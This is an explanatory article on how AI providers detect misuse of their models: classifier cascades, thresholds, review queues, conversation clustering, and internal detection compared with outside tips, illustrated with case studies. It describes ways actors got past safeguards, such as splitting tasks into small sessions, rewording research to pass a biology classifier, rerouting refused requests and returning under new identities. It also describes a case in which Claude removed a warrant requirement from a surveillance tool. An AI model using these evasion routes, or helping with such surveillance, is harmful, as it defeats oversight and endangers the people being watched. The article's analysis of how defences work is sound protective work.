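# How AI providers find out about misuse: internal detection compared with outside tips

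## What counts as misuse, discovery and delay

A provider is a company that runs an AI model for users and can see at least some of their usage, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic does with Claude. Providers look for customers who use the models to defraud people, break into networks, spy on dissidents or manipulate elections. They learn of such misuse through internal detection or outside tips. Internal detection means that the provider's own systems or analysts notice something in the usage data. An outside tip is information that causes the provider to look for a case and comes from someone outside the company, such as another AI company, a social media platform, a security firm, a government, a journalist or a research group. It can be a published report or a private message.

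Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes a case study of a commercial election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia. The platform's makers, whom Anthropic linked to an Istanbul technology company, used Claude to profile voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, manage roughly a thousand fake accounts on X and fill a fake news site with rewritten articles. Anthropic found their Claude account through its internal detections and removed it.

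OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes the other case. Users of a network of ChatGPT accounts posed as romantic partners, investment experts and police officers to extract money from strangers. They were very likely based in Cambodia, probably in or around the city of Poipet. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, and banned the accounts.

### Misuse

Misuse is the use of a model by a person or group for a purpose that the provider's usage policy forbids because it harms others. These policies overlap with criminal law but don't match it exactly. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that since February 2024 the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that violated its usage policies. Anthropic publishes lists of forbidden uses. For agents, which are programs that let a model carry out tasks for a user, *Using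 Agents According to Our Usage Policy* prohibits content that leads to phishing or fraud, impersonation without consent, multiple accounts set up to evade detection, and automated influence operations.

The definition depends on purpose because a single exchange may look harmless. An operator in Kenya had Claude write political posts in batches of exactly 50 and told it to make them read like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. According to Anthropic, the same person used the same template, word for word, to promote retail brands. The instructions and the repetition were evidence of a campaign, which nobody could have detected from one cheerful post about electricity prices.

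Providers also change their rules. Anthropic's revised usage policy takes effect on November 12, 2026. According to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*, it drops a blanket ban on personalised voter targeting but still forbids deceptive targeting and misuse of personal data. Anthropic said in a statement included in Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* that a new section covers deceptive campaigns of any kind, political or commercial, and building tools for them. The Malaysian platform would break both the old and new rules, while an honest campaign that tailors its leaflets to different groups of voters would break only the old ones.

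The rules can also differ between customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows contracts that adapt the restrictions for certain government customers. A count of misuse cases therefore depends partly on which policy applied, to whom and when, which also makes two providers' totals hard to compare.

### The life of a case

A case starts at onset, the first use of the model for the harmful purpose. Onset may come long after someone created the account. Some of the hackers Anthropic investigated used stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software call the model, and one used a single stolen key for roughly three weeks of attacks. The key belonged to a legitimate customer, so an investigator could not tell from the age of the customer's account when the attacks began. Each operation has one onset, even if it uses several accounts. A person in Bangladesh who produced fake news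 with Claude rotated through 29 accounts, and restarting the count with each new account would make a long operation look like a series of short ones.

The first signal comes next. It is the earliest event that causes the provider to look at the case, such as a high score from an automated filter, a pattern an analyst notices, or an email from another company. The origin of the first signal is the case's source, and later evidence does not change it, however much that evidence adds. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that someone had used to build a surveillance platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf, and it linked the work to a commercial intelligence vendor called S2T. The journalism network Forbidden Stories had described an S2T surveillance product in February 2023, based on a brochure in leaked Colombian military files, and its description closely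 matched what Anthropic saw. The match corroborates the finding, but the journalists do not count as the source because Anthropic does not say that their article led it to the account.

Discovery is the moment when someone at the provider judges that the activity is probably misuse. A signal alone is not discovery, since filters raise false alarms and tips can be mistaken or too vague to act on. The standard is "probably" because certainty sometimes comes very late or not at all. Discovery also doesn't require identifying the user, since a provider can be confident that an account is running a scam without knowing who holds it.

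Analysts then investigate what the actor was doing and which other accounts belong to the same operation. Next, the provider usually bans the accounts, and it may also warn victims or report the matter to the authorities. If it publishes its findings, it does so last.

The companies describe their own work in similar steps. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the web page of the team that investigates misuse of Claude, lists six: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen, share. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) gives the sequence "detect, investigate, disrupt and expose". Neither includes the onset of misuse, because a company's process can only start once it has noticed something. "Detect" could refer to the first alert or to the later judgement that the alert was right, so a company that gives a date on which it "detected" an operation may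 mean either.

Two intervals on this line measure how fast a provider was:

detection delay = date of discovery − date of onset

action delay = date of action − date of discovery

The detection delay has two parts. The first runs from onset to the first signal, while nobody at the provider is looking. The second runs from that signal to discovery, while the signal sits in a queue or an analyst checks it. An invented case with an outside tip illustrates both.

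| Event | Date | Days since onset |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | March 1 | 0 |
| First signal: another company sends a tip | April 10 | 40 |
| Discovery | April 14 | 44 |
| Ban | April 17 | 47 |
| Publication | July 31 | 152 |

The detection delay here is 44 days and the action delay is three. The provider was unaware of the misuse for the first 40 days and spent the next four checking the tip. Hiring more people to read tips could have shortened only the four days of checking. A reader who mistook the publication date for the discovery date would calculate a detection delay of 152 days instead of 44.

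That mistake is easy to make with real cases, because the publication date is often the only exact date available. On September 10, 2026, Anthropic published a collection of case studies on misuse it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The gap between disruption and publication was more than eight months for a December case and under two weeks for one from the end of August. Anthropic banned the S2T-linked account in June, and the public learned of the ban at least ten weeks later, from the case studies and from Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). *Anthropic AI cyberattacks* (Kozlowskyj, 2025) describes a similar delay for an earlier espionage campaign, which Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed in November.

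OpenAI is vaguer about the Cambodian network. In a July 31 post, it said it had disrupted the operation "earlier this year", but it gave no dates for the WhatsApp lead, the discovery or the ban, so neither delay can be calculated.

Most misuse never gets a published case study. Anthropic calls its September cases notable and novel, and says they are not typical. In a separate analysis, it examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that these were only the subset with enough detail for a thorough assessment. Published cases are thus a selection from the bans, and the bans cover only the misuse that the provider found.

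### Where first signals come from

Anthropic's threat intelligence page lists four sources through which the team learns of the activity it investigates: detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and "the open source". In intelligence work, the last term means publicly available information, such as news articles, research reports and social media posts, not open-source software.

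Whether a discovery counts as internal or outside depends on where the suspicion came from. Detection tools and the enforcement team are internal, because the tools work on the provider's own data and the team is the provider's own staff. Intelligence partners and open sources are outside. Partners pass on what they have seen elsewhere, and public reports do the same for a general audience. An Anthropic analyst who reads a newspaper article about a troll farm and then searches for it in the usage data is following an outside tip, even though the search takes place inside the company.

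The enforcement team's cases are hard to classify because Anthropic does not say how the team finds them, and some might begin with a complaint. The company invites users to report harmful outputs by email or through a button in the product. Some other providers also take user reports, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A case that begins with a user's complaint has an outside source, even if an employee on the enforcement team opened the file. Anyone who sorts cases by the department that handled them will therefore count some outside tips as internal detections.

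### Seeing the preparation and seeing the effects

The source of a discovery matters because AI providers and outsiders tend to see different stages of the same operation. A social media site usually sees an influence operation once its content is circulating. Anthropic argues that a provider may see it earlier, while the actor is still planning, choosing targets and writing content. The same reasoning applies to fraud and hacking. A messaging service can detect a scam message only after it is sent, and a company can detect an intruder only after the intruder reaches its network, but the provider may have seen someone write the message or the malware.

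Anthropic found the S2T-linked platform early, at the pilot stage, and saw no evidence that the later steps of the vendor's surveillance chain had reached real targets before the ban. The operator had also prepared more than 255 fake social media personas but apparently had not deployed them. In the Cambodian case, the scammers may already have dealt with hundreds of people. This difference does not show that the tip in the Cambodian case was slow, because the two were different kinds of operation and nobody has published the dates. But it is consistent with the idea that outsiders need to see an effect before they can react.

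Internal detection does not always catch misuse early. The Malaysian platform already had about a thousand fake accounts when Anthropic found it, although Anthropic saw no sign that the content had reached authentic communities. Internal detection also led the company to four accounts whose users prepared copy for Russian state media, and in at least one confirmed instance the material had already aired. These users had little to set up, because they supplied finished text to newsrooms that were already running. When text can air so soon after it is written, a provider that detects the writing has little time to act before the broadcast.

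A provider also sees only the part of the preparation that passes through its own model. When Anthropic examined a pro-Russian propaganda operation built around a radio station in the Central African Republic, the reused templates and standing instructions suggested that the actor had done most of the planning offline. Actors also divide their work between services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that threat actors may use different AI models at various points in an operation. Each provider then sees only part of the operation, which can look innocent on its own.

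The larger limit is that the provider loses sight of output once it leaves the service. Anthropic says its visibility into an influence operation ends when the operation goes live, and it turns to open-source research, data from other platforms and public reporting to learn what happened next. The provider's own data contains only the actor's version of those events. The Malaysian operators' dashboards recorded millions of views and likes for one senior official's account, but Anthropic could not verify the figure. OpenAI based its estimate of hundreds of scam targets on the scammers' own communications, and it could not confirm the losses they mentioned.

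Actors have reasons to exaggerate their results, especially when someone else is paying them. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, describes a Russian-origin campaign that used a fake think tank to damage Ukraine's image in Latin America. The operators used ChatGPT to help write internal reports on their successes, and some of the claims were false. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, they asked the model to find incidents in the target countries that they could take credit for, whether or not they had been involved. OpenAI had the reports in its own data but still could not corroborate everything in them.

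## Scoring each exchange with classifiers

To catch someone preparing a scam or an attack, a provider has to find the relevant exchanges among millions of harmless ones. Nobody can read them all, so the large providers run classifiers over their traffic. These are models that score an exchange or an account for how likely it is to break a given rule. The provider sets a threshold and flags anything that scores above it. The system may then block the answer, send the exchange to a more careful model or queue it for a person to read.

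Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of real misuse that the classifier flags, but also raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe setting thresholds at Anthropic for classifiers that guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They ran the classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and chose thresholds at which the system would refuse 0.1% of them. This roughly fixes the false positive rate in advance. Recall is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of the misuse in real traffic, but a provider can estimate it by planting test accounts.

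### What a classifier reads

A classifier can score the user's prompt, the model's answer, the two together, or a longer history. Scoring the prompt lets the system stop a request before the model answers, but many prompts are ambiguous. The answer is better evidence of what the user would get. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced Anthropic's earlier system, which used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the model may help with.

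That design was weak because neither classifier checked the whole exchange, and an answer can look harmless until it is read next to the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which processes the prompt and then checks the answer alongside the prompt, in batches, while the model is still generating it.

To compare the two designs, testers tried to extract detailed answers to eight questions about such weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a serious failure if it drew out answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The older design had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier had two in 226,000. The exchange classifier's failure rate was about half as high, though two failures are too few to measure the improvement precisely. It cost about 50% more to run.

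OpenAI (2025) describes classifiers that assess images and audio as well as text in real time. To find child sexual abuse material, OpenAI also uses a classifier from the non-profit Thorn and blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation. A match against a partner's blocklist still counts as internal detection, because the list identifies known material rather than particular users.

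### Cheap and costly stages

Running a good classifier on every exchange is expensive. The 2025 system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, which is about 19 more refusals.

Anthropic's answer was a cascade, in which a first stage that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a second stage that uses more. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the first stage can have many false positives because it escalates an exchange instead of refusing it, so a user whose harmless question triggers it normally still gets an answer.

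In the version built for real traffic, the first stage is a linear probe. This is a small calculation on the model's activations, the internal numbers that it produces anyway while writing, so it costs almost nothing. During training, the researchers averaged the probe's output over 16 tokens (words or parts of words) so that one odd word would not condemn a whole exchange. When the probe's score passes its threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier that the researchers made by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The system then combines the two scores:

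final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe's score still counts at this point because the two detectors tend to make different mistakes. In tests on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe and a small external classifier together caught more than either did alone, and more than two external classifiers did together.

In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, which scores live traffic without affecting what users receive. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%, so roughly one in 110 escalated exchanges was flagged. Anthropic says the system adds about 1% more computation.

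The 0.05% is a flag rate, which includes any real misuse the system caught. Because misuse is rare, this rate is close to the false positive rate, but it doesn't measure recall. The researchers tested robustness separately, through more than 1,700 hours of attempted attacks, and found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts. That is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but it doesn't establish what share of everyday misuse the system catches, since most misusers are not professional testers and many do things these classifiers were never meant to detect.

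OpenAI divides the work differently, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for its most capable released model. A fast first tier checks only whether a message concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. Anything on those topics goes to a "safety reasoner", a model trained to identify which category of threat, if any, an answer belongs to and to block high-risk answers. A biology student's homework and a question about weapons can therefore both reach the reasoner, which has to tell them apart. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's activations. If they suggest the model is about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue.

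Both companies have described these systems in most detail for weapons and hacking. Romance scams and batches of political posts fall outside OpenAI's two topics, so detecting them depends on other tools. The companies have published much less about those tools.

### Blocking at once or flagging for later

Blocking an exchange prevents its harm without human review, but it interrupts harmless users when the classifier is wrong and alerts hostile users that they have hit a limit. A silent flag has neither drawback, so the provider can set a lower threshold for flagging, but the user already has the answer by the time a reviewer sees the exchange.

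How much that matters depends on how fast the misuse works. In its 2025 safety documentation for ChatGPT agent, a product that carried out tasks for users, OpenAI assumed that someone developing a biological weapon would have to probe the model for weeks or months. In that case, a reviewer who is a few days late can still intervene. But one of the data thieves in Anthropic's September case studies went from first access to bulk theft at a software company within hours, so a review the following week would not have helped that company.

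Blocking alone is also less effective than its success rate suggests. Dataconomy's *OpenAI adds threat filter to its smartest models* (2025) reports that OpenAI tested a monitor for biological threats on its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025, and that the models declined 98.7% of risky prompts. The test did not account for users who try a new prompt after being blocked, and OpenAI said it would keep relying partly on human monitoring.

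If each attempt had an independent 1.3% chance of success, a user who tried 50 times would have a 48% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. But the user would also be blocked about 49 times, so a provider that counts blocks per account would have good reason to investigate.

### Why a flag is not yet a discovery

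Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are misuse. Its first stage has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Its second stage has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 1% on the conversations it receives.

| Conversations per day | Real misuse | Harmless | Share that is misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the first stage | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
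| Flagged by the second stage | 81 | about 100 | 45% |

The first stage wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in a thousand, but harmless conversations outnumber misuse by about 100,000 to one, so fewer than one in a hundred of its flags are real. The second stage removes most of the false flags, but each remaining flag still has only a 45% chance of being misuse. That falls short of the "probably" that discovery requires, so a person or a further check has to establish whether the misuse is real. The system has also missed 19 real cases, which will never enter the queue.

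The second stage may wrongly flag more than the 1% of harmless conversations assumed in this example, because the first stage has already flagged all of them, and whatever made them look suspicious may affect the second stage too. If it wrongly flagged 5%, reviewers would receive about 500 harmless conversations a day alongside the same 81 real ones. It therefore matters that Anthropic's probe and its external classifier tend to make different mistakes.

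Now suppose reviewers can clear 150 flags a day. The system sends them about 181, so the backlog grows by 31 a day and reaches about 930 after 30 days. If reviewers take the flags in order, a new one then waits about six days, and after 60 days the wait is more than 12 days. This wait counts towards the detection delay, even though the classifier raised its flag at once.

The provider could hire more reviewers or raise the threshold. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers the second stage's recall to 80% and its false positive rate to 0.5%. The system would then flag 72 real cases and about 50 harmless ones a day, which the reviewers could clear with time to spare. The old threshold flagged nine more real cases a day, but the reviewers reached only 150 of its 181 flags, and about 67 of those 150 were real. The stricter threshold would let them find about five more real cases a day, and sooner.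 A more sensitive detector helps only if reviewers have time to read what it flags, or if the provider can sort the queue so that the most dangerous cases come first.

Real flag rates can be far higher than the rate in this example. Cunningham and colleagues measured a rate of 0.05%, which would produce 5,000 flags a day from 10 million exchanges, about 33 times what these reviewers could read. A provider can block that many exchanges automatically, but it has to choose which blocks a person should review.

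### From a flagged exchange to an account

One way to choose is to group flags by account. Suppose the 10 million daily conversations come from a million accounts with ten each. In a month, the two stages would wrongly flag about 3,000 harmless conversations. If those errors fell at random, only four or five harmless accounts would have two or more flags. A person who misused the model once a day would get about 24 flags. Two flags on one account are therefore much stronger evidence of misuse than one.

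In practice, though, errors aren't random. A virologist who works on dangerous viruses may trigger a biology classifier every day for legitimate reasons, and so may a security engineer who tests a company's defences. Counting flags per account filters out accidental errors but leaves these people near the top of the list. OpenAI acknowledges that account-level enforcement is a coarse tool for such work. It offers programmes through which verified researchers and defenders can get wider access, though some monitoring and blocking remain.

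When an account reaches a risk threshold in OpenAI's monitoring systems, it may get a deeper automated review and, in some cases, a manual one. Reviewers look for signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation, such as repeated attempts to get practical help that the policy forbids. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, restrict what the model will do for it, ask the user to apply for verified access, or suspend or ban the account. This fits OpenAI's statement in an October 2025 threat report, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*, that it focuses on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

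A business that builds an app on a provider's API may send the requests of thousands of customers through a single account. OpenAI lets such businesses attach a safety identifier to their traffic so that it can act against one end user without affecting the others, but this depends on the business cooperating. Anthropic found a Claude account that belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with the model within days. One customer used it to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. A single score for the account would have combined that hour of activity with everything the other customers were doing.

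### The chikungunya grant

In May 2026, Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus which causes fever and severe pain that can last for months. Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it a new or enhanced property. The researchers wanted to study how easily the virus spreads and how well it evades the immune system. Such work could lead to better vaccines but could also make the virus more dangerous.

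The evidence indicated that Anthropic's own classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the requests. This block was the first signal. Anthropic's reviewers still looked further because the application described civilian researchers but placed the work at a military research institute. The classifier's score could not settle the matter, and the reviewers made the discovery by considering the science together with the institution.

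The investigation led to a platform that resold access to AI models. It served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. The platform's developers knew that the classifiers frustrated these customers, so they routed sensitive requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Blocking a request therefore kept Claude from helping but did not necessarily stop the work. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

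Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic, and informed government authorities and the other affected AI companies. All of this happened in May, so the ban came at most 30 days after the block. It is unknown when the misuse began, because the platform already had customers when the classifier blocked the request.

The operator regained access within days, much less time than the investigation had taken. Within weeks, the platform's developers were working through new consumer subscriptions under new identities, and Claude gave editorial help with papers and other outputs from the same chikungunya research. These described the changes to the virus in terms of lost function instead of gained function. The classifier had worked as intended in May, and it let Anthropic see a platform that no single exchange would have revealed.

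### Harm that no single exchange contains

A classifier that scores one exchange at a time can find only harm that is visible in that exchange. Users can divide harmful work into parts that look harmless, sometimes on purpose and sometimes because large projects consist of small tasks. Anthropic describes an Iranian operator who used Claude to develop malware for spying on people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the operator spread the work over smaller sessions. A group in northern Yemen that was building guided rockets also split its work, and Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests.

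Scoring each exchange separately can also miss misuse in routine paperwork, even when the user hasn't split up a task. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to request quotes, look up suppliers and draft tender documents for goods with both civilian and military uses. Thousands of honest buyers make similar requests every day. The same user also had Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. The briefings showed what the price requests were for, but a system that scores each exchange separately would not connect them.

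Fraud can be equally invisible. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps advertised as fully human, but Claude played most of the supposed singles. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 artificial personas talked with at least 25,000 people. Claude's instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app, and according to Anthropic, no exchange revealed the deception or how the apps made money. A better classifier of single exchanges could not have detected the fraud, because the evidence was in the apps' advertising and payment systems.

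### Research with two uses

Misuse is harder to detect in biology, because the provider may see the whole exchange and still be unable to tell whether it is harmful. Dual-use research can serve beneficial or harmful purposes, and the wording of a request is often the same for both.

Two of Anthropic's cases involved toxins. One researcher compiled an atlas of venom components and built a system to optimise them, saying the aim was to find painkillers and antidepressants. The atlas also covered molecules that act on paralytic targets. Another researcher used Claude to redesign toxins by computer for a national research programme. The biological classifier did little to impede either project, which Anthropic says was by design. It built the classifier to keep novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, whereas these researchers were experts working on new compounds.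 Anthropic banned their accounts in May 2026 because they had used Claude from unsupported regions.

These cases shouldn't count as misses in the classifier's recall, because recall covers only what the classifier's rule prohibits, and these projects fell outside the rule. A provider can truthfully report high recall for known biological weapons while serious dual-use work continues on its service. Anthropic could widen the rule, as it has done for newer models such as Claude Fable 5, but it would then block more of the medical research that it wants to support. For example, the orthopoxvirus application aimed to weaken a virus by deleting a gene, but the same knowledge could help someone avoid weakening it.

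Classifier coverage also varies between models. Another researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's weakest class of models, because the classifiers on stronger models block such work. The classifiers limited what the researcher could gain but did not prevent them from using the service for the project. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mostly clerical help with analysis and study design.

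Anthropic concludes that classifiers cannot be the only safeguard in such fields, and that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to verified users. A classifier cannot determine what a user intends, but a provider may be able to check who the user is. Verification works only if users cannot borrow someone else's identity or access. Anthropic found further research of this kind by searching 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, starting from the institutions instead of the content of single exchanges.

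### Customers whose exchanges are not kept

Most remedies for these limits require the provider to review earlier exchanges. Under zero data retention, the provider does not keep a customer's exchanges after answering them, so it has little to review. Businesses that handle confidential material have good reasons to want this arrangement. A classifier can still score an exchange and block it while the model is answering, but an analyst who later becomes suspicious cannot reread the exchange or compare it with earlier ones.

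OpenAI has had a related problem in its monitoring for misaligned behaviour, which checks whether the model is exceeding a user's instructions. Because the system complies with zero data retention, OpenAI cannot always explain in detail why it stopped a conversation. Separately, some API requests have no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor can check each one but cannot link them into a sequence. Monitoring for misuse would have the same problem when the evidence is spread across several requests.

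The arrangement can also prevent a provider from measuring how long it took to discover misuse by such a customer, because the provider may have no record of the first harmful exchange.

The chikungunya platform sent its customers' requests through a service with zero data retention. Its developers did some of their own work with Claude through accounts outside that arrangement, which is probably how Anthropic learned so much about their plans. After the bans in May, the platform's customers continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention.

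## Grouping usage into clusters and searching it with analysts

When every exchange in an operation looks harmless, a provider can find the operation only by looking at many exchanges together. One method is usage clustering, in which software groups conversations by topic so that patterns show up without anyone reading each conversation. Another is analyst search, in which investigators search the usage data starting from a suspicion, a region or a known actor. Clustering can reveal misuse that nobody expected, while a search can find much smaller operations than clustering can, but only if someone has an idea of what to look for.

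### How Clio groups conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system of the same name that Anthropic built to group Claude conversations. The system takes a sample of conversations and extracts "facets" from each one, attributes such as its language, its length or what the user wanted. Ordinary code can count the turns in a conversation, but describing the request takes a model. Anthropic used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, and told it to write at most two sentences and leave out names and other identifying details. If someone asked for search keywords for a shop that sells garden sheds, the description might be "generate search-engine keywords for a retail website".

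Clio then converts each description into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, so descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means sorts the descriptions into k groups, where Anthropic chooses k in advance. The algorithm places k centre points, assigns each description to the nearest one, and moves each centre to the average of its group. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

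A larger model names and describes each cluster. It reads 50 random descriptions from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside, so that the name captures what sets the cluster apart. To protect privacy, Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and a model removes any cluster whose summary still contains private information. Thousands of clusters may remain, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy that lets an analyst move from a broad heading, such as writing assistance, to a narrow one. The analyst can also colour a map of the clusters by how fast they are growing or how often Claude refused the requests.

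The researchers tested the system on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and it placed 94% in the correct category out of 20. On a similar set about harmful topics, which is the more relevant test for finding misuse, accuracy fell to 84%. They attribute much of the drop to overlapping categories and to Claude's evasiveness about such topics, which also made the test conversations worse.

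When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the privacy check on summaries, and a small number of authorised staff can trace a cluster back to its accounts. These runs also include some traffic from businesses that use Anthropic's API directly, but exclude trusted organisations with zero data retention agreements.

### Coordinated accounts

In one safety run, Clio produced a large cluster of requests for search keywords on the same topic, from many different accounts. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together, and banned them. Another cluster contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts that used the same complex prompt. Anthropic does not usually ban an account for one violation of that kind, so these users lost access because of the coordination.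 Clio also flagged heavy traffic from several accounts that turned out to be reselling access to Claude.

Clio compares descriptions of what users want, so it can group prompts that have no wording in common. Several of these operations used formats that would have evaded a simpler tool that searched for repeated text.

In all these cases, people discovered the abuse after a cluster gave the first signal. Anthropic does not ban accounts based on a cluster alone, because a cluster can include innocent users. When staff checked 5,904 assignments by hand, an average of 3% of the conversations in each cluster did not clearly belong there. Even a correct assignment is weak evidence of abuse in a case like the first one, because many honest marketers ask for keywords. Tamkin and colleagues do not report how many suspicious clusters turned out to be harmless or how long the banned accounts had been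 active, so their cases show that clustering can find coordinated abuse, but not how reliably or quickly.

Anthropic also ran Clio when it expected new kinds of misuse, such as during the October 2024 launch of computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a desktop, and before that year's US elections. For the elections, a model first checked whether each conversation related to US politics or voting, and Clio clustered the ones that did. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic then removed was ordinary campaigning, which its policy forbade at the time.

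### Finding the classifiers' mistakes

Clustering can also help a provider find where the classifiers that score single exchanges make mistakes. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning each of 500,000 conversations from two weeks in late 2024 was, from 1 to 5. They compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Averages smooth out disagreements about individual conversations, so agreement at that level may well be weaker.

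The clusters where the two measures differed were more useful than the overall figure. The classifiers often flagged requests for help with CVs, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details and the policy bans tracking individuals. They also flagged security-related programming questions and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit material. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes.

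Those percentages don't measure recall, because some conversations in each cluster may have been within the rules. The standard of comparison was also another model's ratings, although on 200 conversations these correlated well with human reviewers' ratings (0.84). The method gives a provider a list of topics where its classifiers probably need work, without staff having to read unflagged conversations at random.

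### What a sample misses

Clustering 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81 at 2024 prices, or about a twentieth of a cent each. A service with 10 million conversations a day could cluster all of them for about $4,900 a day. But the estimate assumes that conversations average 1,000 tokens, and a single request to an agent can involve hundreds of thousands, so a provider may decide to analyse only a sample.

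Suppose it samples 1% of conversations at random. Each conversation has a 99% chance of being left out, so the chance of missing an actor entirely is:

chance of missing every conversation = 0.99ⁿ

where n is the number of conversations the actor has had. One sampled conversation does not make a pattern, however. The last column of the table assumes that an analyst would need to see at least five.

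| Actor's conversations | Average number sampled | Chance that none is sampled | Chance that at least five are sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 60% | about 0.01% |
| 500 | 5 | 0.7% | 56% |
| 5,000 | 50 | almost 0 | almost 100% |

An actor with 500 conversations will almost certainly appear in the sample, but has only a slightly better than even chance of appearing often enough to form a pattern. An actor with 50 conversations has a 40% chance of appearing at all and almost no chance of forming a pattern. Claims that a provider monitors its traffic through sampling therefore mean little unless the provider also states the size of the sample and the size of the operations it is trying to catch.

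If the number of clusters, k, is small, each cluster is broad, and a modest operation is lost among many innocent conversations. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because they could help someone work out how much coordinated activity would escape notice.

### The lone user

Even an unlimited sample would not solve the problem of an actor who works alone. Anthropic describes one Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, who used the model to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform, Lakana 360, monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks. It can recognise people by voice when they change SIM cards and flag those who use encryption. One component writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number, and Claude removed its warrant requirement at the operator's request.

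An ordinary Clio run would remove a cluster that contained only this account, however many conversations it held, because a cluster must meet a minimum number of accounts as well as conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from Clio's output, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of a cluster small enough to remove. It does not treat the safety runs separately.

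A safety run has no such minimum, but the consultant could still escape notice. Building the platform meant writing databases, interfaces and telecoms software, so k-means would probably scatter the conversations among those of honest developers. Suppose 20 of the consultant's conversations landed in a cluster of 1,000. The model that names the cluster reads 50 random descriptions from it, and on average only one would be the consultant's. The model is also instructed to choose a name that reflects most of the descriptions, so the analyst would see a cluster about telecoms software. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

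Anthropic found the consultant but does not say how, so we cannot tell from the case which method works on a lone user. By then, the platform was running on local servers with local models, so the ban ended the consultant's design work with Claude but did not affect the platform.

Stronger privacy guarantees would make lone users even harder to see. Clio has no formal guarantee, and Anthropic relies on tests of how much private information gets through. *Urania* (2025) introduced the first pipeline for summarising conversations with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the output would be nearly the same if any one conversation were missing from the data. It does this partly by releasing only keywords that several conversations share. That suits published statistics about how people use AI, but a safety team looking for one dangerous conversation needs output that reveals it.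 A provider can meet both needs by applying the guarantee to what it publishes and keeping a separate, restricted system for investigations.

### Summarising one user at a time

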